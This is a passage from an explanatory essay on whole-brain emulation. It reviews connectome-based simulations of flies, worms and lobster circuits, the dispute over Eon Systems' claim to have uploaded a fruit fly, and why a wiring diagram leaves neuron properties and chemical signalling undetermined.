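w = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275

The sign is positive if neuron j excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. Electron microscope images don't show this directly, so the team used software that predicts a neuron's chemical transmitter from the appearance of its synapses. The team then assumed that the transmitters GABA and glutamate inhibit and that all others excite. In these equations, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most connections in a fly's brain have only a few synapses, so a neuron usually needs many inputs close together in time to fire.

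The team tuned only one number, the 0.275 millivolts that each synapse contributes, and took the other values from earlier research. They set the synapse value so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The tuning therefore guaranteed that sugar would activate MN9, but it didn't determine which neurons would carry the signal or how the model would respond to other tastes.

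In each experiment, the team made some sensory neurons fire and recorded which other neurons became active over one simulated second. When the sugar neurons fired at 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 spikes a second, 455 did. Model neurons never fire unless something excites them, so more than 99 per cent of the brain stayed silent even at the higher rate. MN9's response to sugar depended on the wiring. With the real connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in every run, but when the team shuffled the strengths at random, it did so in only one run out of 100.

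Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent agreed. One experiment, which tested 106 of the predictions, slightly inflates this figure. The team used light to activate one type of neuron at a time in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the other 95 types, four also produced movement. The model was right about 101 types, or 95 per cent, but because only 14 types moved the proboscis, someone who predicted "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent. Without this experiment, the model agreed with real flies 84 per cent of the time, which is probably the better measure of how well it works.

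Some of the model's successes were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Activating the neurons in real flies confirmed both predictions.

Another success involved two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both connect directly to a neuron that helps trigger grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, although the wiring diagram might suggest that both would, and recordings from flies matched the prediction. Shiu and colleagues then found three inhibitory neurons in the model that receive signals from the second group and suppress the grooming neuron. When they silenced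 these three in the model, the second group could activate the grooming neuron. They had not yet tested this explanation in flies, but it shows how a running copy can become less opaque. They had built the model without knowing why the two groups differed, and experiments on it gave them a specific explanation to test.

The model's failures suggest what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron that is itself inhibitory, so it may work by reducing that neuron's inhibition of other cells. Every neuron in the model is silent at rest, so there is no inhibition to reduce. The model also failed to predict that another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding. Real flies fed less when the team silenced Usnea cells, and also when it disabled a gene the cells need to make neuropeptides, a class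 of chemical messengers. Usnea therefore probably relies on signals that the connectome doesn't record.

Shiu and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on their assumptions. Making every synapse 30 per cent stronger or weaker reduced accuracy only to 85 to 88 per cent. But when they assumed that glutamate excites neurons instead of inhibiting them, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding. In this model, whether a connection excites or inhibits seems to matter more than its exact strength.

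### Training a circuit on a guess about its purpose

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, without assuming that all neurons behave alike. This part has 64 known cell types. They took a pattern of wiring from partial reconstructions of the tissue and repeated it across 721 columns to cover most of what one eye sees. The model had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. It represented a typical fly's circuit, since no individual fly's wiring repeats so perfectly.

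The wiring left 734 numbers unknown. These were the resting voltage of each cell type, how quickly it responds, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. The team guessed that the circuit's job is to detect motion, and set these numbers by training the model to estimate the movement in video clips, not by measuring them. A second, smaller network translated the model's activity into an estimate. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.

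The team trained 50 versions of the model and compared them with 26 earlier studies of real flies, none of which it had used in training. Real visual neurons tend to respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening. The typical prediction across the versions was right for all 32 cell types in which scientists had measured this difference, and the version that performed best on the task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons, the fly's best-known motion detectors, detect motion, and which kinds of edges they respond to.

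Both the wiring and the guess were necessary. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted neurons' preferences for light and dark, but it poorly predicted which direction of motion a neuron would respond to. A model trained using only which cell types connect, without the detailed pattern of connections between individual neurons, also predicted poorly.

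Even with the right wiring and the right task, training sometimes produced the wrong mechanism. In real flies, a subtype called T4c responds to upward motion. Among the 50 versions of the model, T4c responded to upward motion in some, to downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in the rest. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The correct group did best, but its error was less than half a per cent lower than the error of the group with up and down reversed. Anyone judging the models only by how well they detected motion could easily have chosen a wrong one.

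Lappalainen and colleagues traced the reversal to two types of neuron that feed into T4c. In the versions that preferred downward motion, these two types had swapped their preferences for light and dark. One measurement in a real fly could therefore rule out a group of models and settle how several other neurons behave. Experimenters can use a model in this way to choose the most useful measurement, even if nobody fully understands the model.

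The team also tested when the method should work, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They pretended to know only a network's wiring, trained a copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10 per cent of all possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. If the copy also started with rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. These results are encouraging because brains are sparsely connected, but a digit recogniser is much simpler than a brain, and its designers know exactly what it is for.

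Lappalainen and colleagues needed a correct idea of what the fly's motion circuit does, whereas Hanson's uploaders were supposed to manage without one. That difference is important because scientists had a good guess about this circuit after decades of study, but, as Fiete pointed out, nobody knows what most of the circuits in a whole brain do. Even this circuit does more than detect motion, and Lappalainen and colleagues did not try to model its other functions.

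### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

Neither of these models had a body, but in March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly next to an animation of its brain activity. The fly walks around a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae and finds some banana to eat. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Futurism quoted the company's claim that the emulated brain's own circuits were driving the behaviour.

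Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team, which included Shiu, combined his group's brain model with Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model and NeuroMechFly, other researchers' simulated fly body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program stimulates the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few "descending" neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. One type sets the virtual fly's forward speed, for example, and two others steer it. The brain and body models exchange information every 15 milliseconds.

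Controllers separate from the brain model move the legs. They were trained to imitate how real flies walk, and they turn a command such as "go forward" into steps. The team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body. The visual model runs at the same time, but Eon Systems calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does. The company adds that hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing, and that the demonstration does not prove a brain's structure is enough to produce all of a fly's behaviour.

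The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video provides almost no evidence about the brain model. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated movement, and Eon's system simulates none of them. Because the simulated body already has routines for walking and grooming, nearly any signal that starts the right routine at the right moment will produce fly-like behavior. A short program that made the body groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk could do this. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown a virtual fly doing much the same things without a connectome.

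Some of Eon's advisers objected to the word "uploaded". According to Mindplex's essay *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised the company not to make the claim without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted his comment. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in degrees. The essay argues that, if so, Shiu and colleagues' model was already a partial upload before it had a body, and so is any other model that uses real wiring. In response, Carboncopies, Koene's foundation, called for agreed definitions and ways to test such claims.

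The brain model in Eon's system linked sugar to feeding and dust to grooming through the fly's real wiring, as it had before it had a body, so it's fair to say that it contributed to the behavior. But the critics are right that the video can't show whether the wiring was needed.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how much errors in a copied brain matter. One pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, so brains may tolerate errors as well. Another replied that rounding errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel, whereas leaving out a chemical signal changes the whole brain in the same direction. For instance, a tiny dose of LSD has a very large effect. The second reader's argument better fits the results from Shiu and colleagues' model. That model tolerated changes in synaptic strength well but failed where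 it lacked a whole process, such as signalling by neuropeptides.

### What survives when someone shuffles the wiring

Replacing a virtual fly's connectome with a scrambled one is one way to find out what the connectome contributes. Muñoz Arias (2026) did this in *The cyborg fly* with two newer connectomes, one from a female and one from a male, which include the nerve cord as well as the brain. Each gave a network of about 160,000 neurons, modeled with the same equations that Shiu and colleagues used. Muñoz Arias connected the networks to simulated bodies and listed everything that engineers had to add.

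The wiring alone produced several responses. Sugar on the tip of the proboscis made it extend in every run. The motor neuron MN9 stopped firing when Muñoz Arias shuffled connections across the whole nervous system, but kept firing when the shuffling only exchanged partners of the same cell type. It almost stopped when every connection stayed in place but the numbers of synapses changed. Feeding therefore seems to depend on which cell types connect and how strongly, but not on which individual cells within those types connect. This helps indicate how much detail a copy must preserve, though it applies to only one reflex.

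The networks also resisted pushes on a leg joint. This reflex appeared in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors, so it doesn't depend much on the details of the body.

The virtual fly could not, however, stand or walk, and it tipped over even with all six legs on the ground. The leg circuits rarely produced a rhythm in the model that simulated individual spikes. A different model of the same wiring, which tracked average firing rates, produced rhythms in many of the legs, but the six legs were still uncoordinated. The fly could not stay stable in the air either. To make it walk or fly, Muñoz Arias had to add controllers like those in Eon's system. Signals from the connectome could then make the controllers turn the fly or speed it up.

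Muñoz Arias suggests three possible reasons. The number of synapses may be a poor measure of a connection's strength. The models leave out neuromodulation, learning and most gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. And the simulated body may respond to forces differently from a real one. The results show that a whole connectome, with simple neurons and the same strength for every synapse, is not enough to make this virtual body walk. Because they can't distinguish between the three explanations, they don't prove that a fly's wiring lacks the information needed for walking.

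The most revealing experiment concerned another group's fly. Minnick and colleagues had put the female connectome into a simulated body and reported that it found food by smell, while flies with shuffled wiring mostly failed. This looked like good evidence that the wiring could navigate. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and found that a rule written by hand did the steering, by slowing the legs on the side where the smell was stronger. The connectome supplied only one number, which expressed how attractive the smell was. Muñoz Arias then fixed that number at +1 in every fly and repeated the test:

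| Version of the network | Food sources found, out of 32, using the network's own number | Food sources found with the number fixed at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Important smell neurons removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

A scrambled or damaged brain navigated as well as an intact one when the number was fixed. The intact brain did no better than a fly wandering at random when the hand-written rule was switched off. Muñoz Arias had to fill some gaps in the original system's description, and the rebuilt version wasn't identical to the original, which had found 30.25 sources. But the comparison shows that a simulated fly can depend on its wiring for one signal and still get its navigation skill from a rule its engineers wrote. The same caution applies to Eon's fly. Muñoz Arias also mentions work in which a worm's connectome steered a fly's body through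 a program that had learned to translate the worm's activity into the fly's movements.

The male and female networks sometimes behaved differently. The halteres, small organs that sense rotation, drove the flight muscles strongly enough to lift the fly in the male but not in the female. Muñoz Arias traced this to indirect connections that were 4 to 20 times stronger in the male. It is unknown whether real flies differ in this way, and because each network came from a single animal, the difference may reflect the individuals or the mapping. Neither simulated fly extended its proboscis when sugar touched its feet, although real flies do. These results come from a preprint by one researcher. Most tests used only five shuffled networks, so a single difference between real and shuffled wiring could easily be due to chance.

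In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network based on the fly's brain to walk, turn and fly. They kept the brain's connections fixed and used training to determine what each neuron does with its inputs. The network first imitated an existing controller that could walk and fly, then improved through trial and error. In the hardest walking test, a sharp turn at speed, its average error in direction was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 degrees for a network with rewired connections in which every neuron kept the same number of inputs and outputs, and 13.9 degrees for a conventional artificial network.

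The fly's wiring therefore seems to be a good starting point for learning to control a fly's body. But the trained model's update rule is whatever worked in training, so the model is only a simulation, like the networks Mitelut proposes. Muñoz Arias's fly uses a rough attempt at the biological update rule, but its legs don't coordinate.

### Worms, fish, mice and people

Models of the worm *C. elegans* still fall short of a faithful emulation, although it has only 302 neurons and scientists published the first map of its connections in 1986. About ten complete maps now exist, from both sexes and several stages of development. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that combine the worm's nervous system with its body and surroundings can reproduce some basic behaviours. Shiu and colleagues note that measurements of signals spreading through the worm's nervous system don't match its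 wiring well. Errors in modelling individual neurons may also matter more in such a small brain, because many of its neurons have jobs that no other cell can do.

Microscopes can record activity from about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain at once, but researchers were still checking its full connectome in 2025. Models based on parts of the wiring have accurately predicted activity in the circuit that holds the eyes steady. Others, with simulated bodies, reproduce the way the fish swims along with a moving scene. Zanichelli and colleagues expect better models once the full connectome is available, because scientists can then compare the wiring with activity across most of the brain.

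The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in such detail by 2025 was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people had checked only a small fraction of the neurons. That year, researchers ran a model of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Without a map of the whole cortex, a model of this size has to get most of its wiring from statistical rules, such as how often one type of neuron connects to another. It can show that the computing is feasible and help scientists study typical cortical activity, but it doesn't copy any particular mouse's brain.

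Human-scale simulations test hardware and are even further from emulation. Researchers have run networks of about the right size on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, but, as in the Fudan simulation, the wiring isn't that of any human brain. Even in the largest mapped piece of human cortex, people had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the speed at which chips exchange data now limit large simulations more than computing power does. They estimate that one modern graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a simple model of a whole mouse brain, but the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the chip has 288 gigabytes.

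### How close any model comes to an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues rate models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions rather than by neuron count, which is a poor way to rank them. Some dimensions concern what a model does, such as how complex its behaviour is, how long it can keep learning, and whether it responds properly in situations unlike those used to build it. Others concern what is inside the model, and a "minimal brain emulation" must meet a set of requirements on these. The table shows the two ends of each internal scale and what Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model has.

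| Feature | Low end | High end | Shiu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or invented | A complete, verified connectome | A fly's connectome |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | About 91 per cent of the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, perhaps including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Connections that strengthen, grow and disappear | None |
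| Neuron model | Simple units without spikes | Neurons with several compartments | Single points that spike |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | Fine enough for individual spikes |

The fly model does well on connections and just passes the 90 per cent threshold for a "whole brain", but it has no plasticity or neuromodulation. Eon Systems gave it a body, which lets people watch it behave but does not change its entry in the last column. Zanichelli and colleagues found no model of any animal that scored highly on all ten dimensions, and some of the features they looked for were missing from every model.

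## Experiments on what a wiring diagram leaves undetermined

The fly models needed numbers that no connectome contains, such as the strength of a synapse. *Connectomes* (2026), a review of the field, therefore calls such a model "a twin of the wiring" rather than a twin of the living brain. Work on a very small circuit in lobsters suggests that a great many sets of values for the missing numbers would produce an animal's normal activity. If so, modellers who found a set that reproduced this activity would not know whether it matched the values in the animal.

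### Many settings for one rhythm

Degeneracy means that many different settings of a circuit's parameters can produce the same activity. The best-known demonstration concerns the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that moves a crustacean's stomach. In one of its patterns, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts in turn, repeating the cycle about every second and a half. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to tune the circuit to produce this rhythm.

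They reduced it to three model neurons: a pacemaker, which bursts by itself, and two followers, LP and PY, which fire as they recover from the pacemaker's inhibition. Seven synapses, all inhibitory, connect the three. The team gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to about as strong as a synapse can usefully be. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different amounts of each ion channel. Three of the synapses had six possible strengths and the other four had five, so the number of possible circuits was:

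5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 135,000 × 150 = 20,250,000

Simulating all of them took several months. In 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 per cent, the neurons fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, using recordings of 99 lobsters to work out the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, fell within the normal range on all 15. These working circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. For six of the seven synapses, they also included every strength the team had tried, so some circuits worked with one of those synapses missing. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was almost always weak in the working circuits, as it is in real animals.

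Lobsters vary, so a range that covers 99 of them is fairly wide, and the working circuits might have resembled each other only loosely. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked three working circuits and grouped each with the others that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on every feature. The groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits. Even within these groups, most synapses varied across the whole range of strengths.

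The model leaves out two of the circuit's cell types and treats each neuron as a single point. Prinz and colleagues accept that some of the settings might fail in a real lobster, whose circuit has to keep working while various chemicals modify it. But researchers have since found similar variety in quite different models. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), 7 of 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range among circuits that all produced the same version of the pyloric rhythm. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* (2025) describes models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the mammalian brain that helps to keep similar memories apart. Four of them had similar activity and did this job about equally well, although their synaptic strengths were very different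 and an entire cell type never fired in one of them.

People who want to copy brains may therefore not need to get every synapse exactly right. But they can't be careless, because almost 98 per cent of the lobster circuits failed the stricter test. The values have to balance one another, and a modeller who averaged each synapse's strength over many animals could end up with a combination that would not work in any of them.

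The same simulations also showed a more serious problem for anyone relying on a connectome. Circuits with identical synapses but different versions of the neurons produced very different activity. In one, LP fired continuously while the other two neurons stayed silent, and in another the followers burst in the wrong order. Even a perfect wiring diagram that gave the strength of every synapse would be the same for both. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested 100 models that produced similar rhythms from different parameters. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. If other circuits are similar, errors in the ion channel properties that connectomes omit do more harm than errors in the synapses they record.

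### Activating a worm's neurons one at a time

An experimenter can directly measure how signals travel through a nervous system by activating one neuron and seeing which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this for almost every neuron in the head of the worm *C. elegans* (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023).

The researchers bred worms in which each neuron made a light-sensitive protein, for switching it on, and a fluorescent indicator of its activity. They used coloured labels to identify each neuron. The worms were awake but could not move. Every 30 seconds the team activated one neuron with a laser while recording the rest. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The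 true number is probably higher, because the results for many pairs were too inconsistent to be conclusive.

A signal can reach a neuron through intermediaries, so it isn't enough to check whether two neurons touch. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation from the connectome, using gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit, and activated the same neurons in it. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But the simulation's predictions of how strongly each neuron would respond had an R² below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

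Perhaps the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths. The team tested this by fitting the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding any connections. The predictions improved but were still poor, so the team looked for signals that don't travel along the wiring.

Neurons can release chemicals away from their synapses. Many of these are neuropeptides, which cells store in small packets called dense-core vesicles. The chemicals drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. This "wireless" or extrasynaptic signalling does not appear in a wiring diagram. Neuroscientists mostly associate it with changes in neurons' excitability over many minutes.

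Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts release from dense-core vesicles but should not affect ordinary synapses. The mutants' responses matched the anatomical predictions somewhat better, though still badly. The clearest case was a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. According to the wiring, activating RID should have no effect on three types of neuron. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

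The team found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants. These signals were about as fast as the others, and some took less than a second. Fifty-three is few compared with the 1,310, but the test could only detect pairs with no working route through the wiring. As an earlier version of the paper (2022) points out, any neuron in the network can reach any other in at most four steps, so 53 is surprisingly many.

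Some of the mismatch may come from the simulation, which relied on standard assumptions about timing that could be wrong. But Randi and colleagues also found many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse in which activating one had no measurable effect on the other, and that observation doesn't depend on a simulation. A more serious problem is that the modified worms crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less, so their signalling may have been abnormal too. Wireless signals may also matter less in a large brain, where chemicals have further to drift. But mammals have the necessary peptides and receptors, including in the cortex, and some of Byrnes's examples of awkward brain chemistry come from mammals, so we can't assume that human brains are free of the problem.

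Wiring can predict some things well, such as how similar neurons' activity is. In *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* (2026), a simplified version of a connectome accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in this similarity, and the full connectome for 56 per cent. This test is less demanding than the one in the worm. Similar activity doesn't show whether one neuron drives the other or a third drives both, and an emulation has to get that difference right.

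### Known wiring, unknown neurons

Suppose that a map shows every connection and its strength, and that there are no wireless signals. The properties of the neurons are still unknown. A tiny example shows what this leaves open. Neurons A and B receive the same input, and both excite neuron C through synapses of strength 1. A responds to the input with activity *a*, B responds with activity *b*, and C adds them up:

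C = a + b

An experimenter records C and finds an activity of 6. A model with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5 fits this, and so does one with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. Both models have the correct wiring and output, but they differ in which neuron contributes more to C. If someone silences A, C falls to 5 in the first model and to 1 in the second. If the experimenter knows the wiring, recording A would also settle the matter, because B must supply the rest. But if the synapses could have any strength, a recording of A would not reveal how much A contributes to C.

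Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the same problem in much larger networks. One simulated network, the "teacher", stands in for a brain. A second, the "student", has the same wiring but starts with the wrong values for properties of its neurons, such as their gains (how strongly each responds to input) and biases (how active each is without input). The researchers then train the student to behave like the teacher. Their preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that the right wiring is often not enough to predict the teacher's neural activity, even if they also know which task the network performs. But when they trained the student to match recordings of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it also predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well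 above chance, whereas such predictions failed without the connectome.

The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe that activity. A circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing might contain thousands of neurons, but their activity would mostly rise and fall together as the fly turned, so recording a few would reveal a lot about the others. The theory also identifies which neurons are most worth recording.

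This is encouraging, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect scientists to map the wiring of much larger brains than they can record cell by cell. But the teachers were all simulations, including the two that used real fly wiring. The student also had the same kinds of parts as its teacher, so a correct setting always existed. A model of the worm's nervous system may have no such setting. Randi and colleagues' simulation fitted badly even with the most favourable strengths, and adjusting gains and biases can't replace a signal that the model lacks. The dimensionality of everything a whole brain does in an animal's lifetime is also unknown, and is presumably far higher than that of a circuit that performs one task.

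Others have tried to narrow the choice with general facts about how brains behave. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) describe realistic models of spiking neurons as "necessarily underconstrained" even with the best available wiring data. They chose between readings of the connectome by requiring activity to be stable and realistic.

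### The right activity from the wrong mechanism

A model can therefore match recordings for the wrong reasons, and its builders may have no way to tell. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, showed how easily this happens. They simulated two circuits that each keep a running total of their input, as an animal might when weighing evidence. In both, the neurons' activity z changes according to the same equation:

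τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

Here u is the input, b determines how it reaches the neurons, J contains the strengths of the connections between them, and τ is the time a single neuron takes to lose its activity.

The first circuit, a "line attractor", holds a memory by feeding a pattern of activity back into itself. If a fraction λ of the pattern returns, the pattern fades over a time of τ/(1 − λ). With a τ of 10 milliseconds and a λ of 0.99, the memory lasts for about a second, and with a λ of 1 it never fades. The second circuit is a chain in which each pattern of activity sets off the next and then dies away, so λ is zero for every pattern and the memory lasts only until activity reaches the end of the chain.

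Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard kind of model to the recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both were line attractors, which was wrong for the chain. Qian and colleagues suggest that a small model has too few units to form a long chain, so it can only hold a memory by feeding activity back into itself. The problem can disappear when every neuron is recorded. In the simplest version of their mathematics, an unlimited recording of the whole circuit is enough to recover its true connections.

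The fitted models weren't constrained by a connectome, so this result counts most heavily against plans like Mitelut's, which would train a copy on recordings alone. Knowing the wiring reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since Lappalainen and colleagues gave their models the fly's real wiring and in some of them the T4c neurons still preferred the wrong direction. Qian and colleagues recommend testing a supposed mechanism by disturbing the activity directly. Zanichelli and colleagues also call for perturbations, because recordings of undisturbed activity often can't determine a model's parameters.

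The builders of an emulation of this kind might believe a false explanation of how it works, which could be worse than having no explanation. They could find feedback in the model and conclude that the brain remembers by feedback. They might also rely on what neuroscientists know about the original circuit when the copy works differently. These mistakes may not show up in ordinary use. The two versions of the A, B and C circuit behave identically until something, such as a drug, affects A but not B. Then one loses a sixth of its output and the other loses five sixths.

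### What the measurements teach

The experiments that settle a model's parameters can also reveal what neurons do. Biologists had linked a worm neuron called AVJ to forward movement after egg-laying. When Randi and colleagues activated AVJ, the neuron AVD responded. AVD is active when a worm backs away from something it has sensed, so AVJ probably helps to coordinate backward movement too. Building a model can also reveal what neurons do. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of the neurons that control the worm's direction. When nothing stimulated the model, its forward neurons settled at a higher level of activity than its reversal neurons, which suggests that the circuit is biased towards forward movement.

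Building an emulation may therefore make it less opaque, though probably less than these examples suggest. The AVJ result was informative because earlier experiments had already connected AVD with backing away. Without them, the team would have learned only a fact about the parts, that one neuron excites another. Randi and colleagues also built a simulation directly from their measured responses, and it predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the one based on the connectome. The simulation built from measured responses describes how signals spread but doesn't explain what the worm uses them for.

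*To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) proposes such measurements for the whole worm. Researchers would use light to control and record its neurons in many animals, then train a model on the combined data. Randi and colleagues activated only one neuron at a time, which can't reveal effects that appear only when two are activated together. With hundreds of thousands of experiments, the project could test each of the 45,451 pairs formed by the worm's 302 neurons several times. It could not test all of the more than 4.5 million groups of three, and would have to rely on the model to predict the effects of those it didn't test.

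Haspel and colleagues think they can combine data from different worms because each neuron has much the same form and function in every individual, but this is only partly true. In Randi and colleagues' experiments, one neuron's response to another varied between trials and between animals, and sometimes switched between excitation and inhibition. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that the existing data are too sparse for a whole-worm model, and that researchers need to measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same animal and repeat this in many animals.

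The larger hope is a "Rosetta-stone-like translation" between connectomes labelled with molecules and the way neurons function, according to the proposal quoted in Discover Magazine's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System*. If researchers learned that translation from worms and it held for other animals, they could scan a bigger brain and determine from the scan how its neurons behave, without activating them one by one. This would make emulation far easier, but the builders would learn less about that brain because they would have skipped the experiments that show what its circuits do.

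Measurements of human brains are much poorer. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues' review *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement* (2026) proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale". The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* explains that the scale relates the fidelity a model can achieve to how fine, complete and easy to update its underlying measurements are. The review is about "digital twins", models of a particular living person's brain that researchers keep up to date. Zhang and colleagues would build one by combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the person's whole brain. Most of the twin's synapses would be educated guesses, and if the lobster circuit is any guide, many different sets of guesses would fit the same scan.

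Zhang and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to correct a twin by repeatedly comparing it with the living brain. Researchers can't do this with an emulation made by slicing up a brain. If the recordings made beforehand leave two settings equally likely, nobody can silence a neuron in that brain to find out which is right.

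## How a running emulation could be studied, and the limits of such study

Slicing up a brain ends experiments on it, but researchers could run new ones on a working emulation. They could silence any neuron in the model, see what changed, and restore it. Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulation to provide an "ideal test bed" for neuroscience, and Asimov Press similarly argues that it would combine the realism of a nervous system with the ease of manipulating software. If they are right, an emulation would be most opaque when it first ran and would become less so as people experimented on it.

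*How brains are built* (2017) equates understanding a brain "computationally" with understanding it well enough to simulate it fully, which suggests that an emulation would have little opacity to reduce. It cites Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not build. But that remark implies only that building a thing is necessary for understanding it, not that it is sufficient. The clerk who ran the three-unit circuit for years without noticing what it detected is a counterexample to the stronger claim.

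### What software allows and tissue does not

In a living brain, electrodes and microscopes record only some of the neurons some of the time, and whatever they miss is lost. In an emulation, every voltage and synaptic strength is already a number in a computer's memory. Storing them all would be hard. Saving two bytes per neuron a thousand times a second would produce about 280 megabytes a second for a fly and 170 terabytes a second for a person, not counting synapses. But if researchers saved the emulation's complete state at one moment, along with its later inputs and the random numbers it used, they could rerun the next minute exactly and record whatever they had missed.

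A full recording would show which activity accompanies which behaviour, but not which activity causes it. It would also contain a huge number of patterns, many of them due to chance. *How Blue is the Sky?*, a critique of the Blue Brain project's detailed simulations of rodent cortex, points out that when simulations increase the number of patterns people can observe, it becomes hard to say what chance alone would have produced.

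Saved states are more useful for finding causes. In Randi and colleagues' worms, one neuron's response to another varied from trial to trial, and no two trials began with the nervous system in the same state. With an emulation, researchers could start two copies from the same saved state and change one thing in one of them. Suppose they show both copies of an emulated woman a photograph of her sister, and in one copy they silence a group of neurons for a tenth of a second as the picture appears. If only that copy fails to recognise the sister, the silencing caused the failure on that occasion.

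If a copy fails after researchers silence a group of its neurons, the failure might have nothing to do with what that group normally does. Brains are probably chaotic, so even a trivial change will make two copies diverge. Researchers would therefore have to compare altered and unaltered copies many times with different random numbers, and check whether silencing unrelated neurons caused failures just as often. They could then say how much difference the group makes and in what circumstances, which they could not learn from a recording alone.

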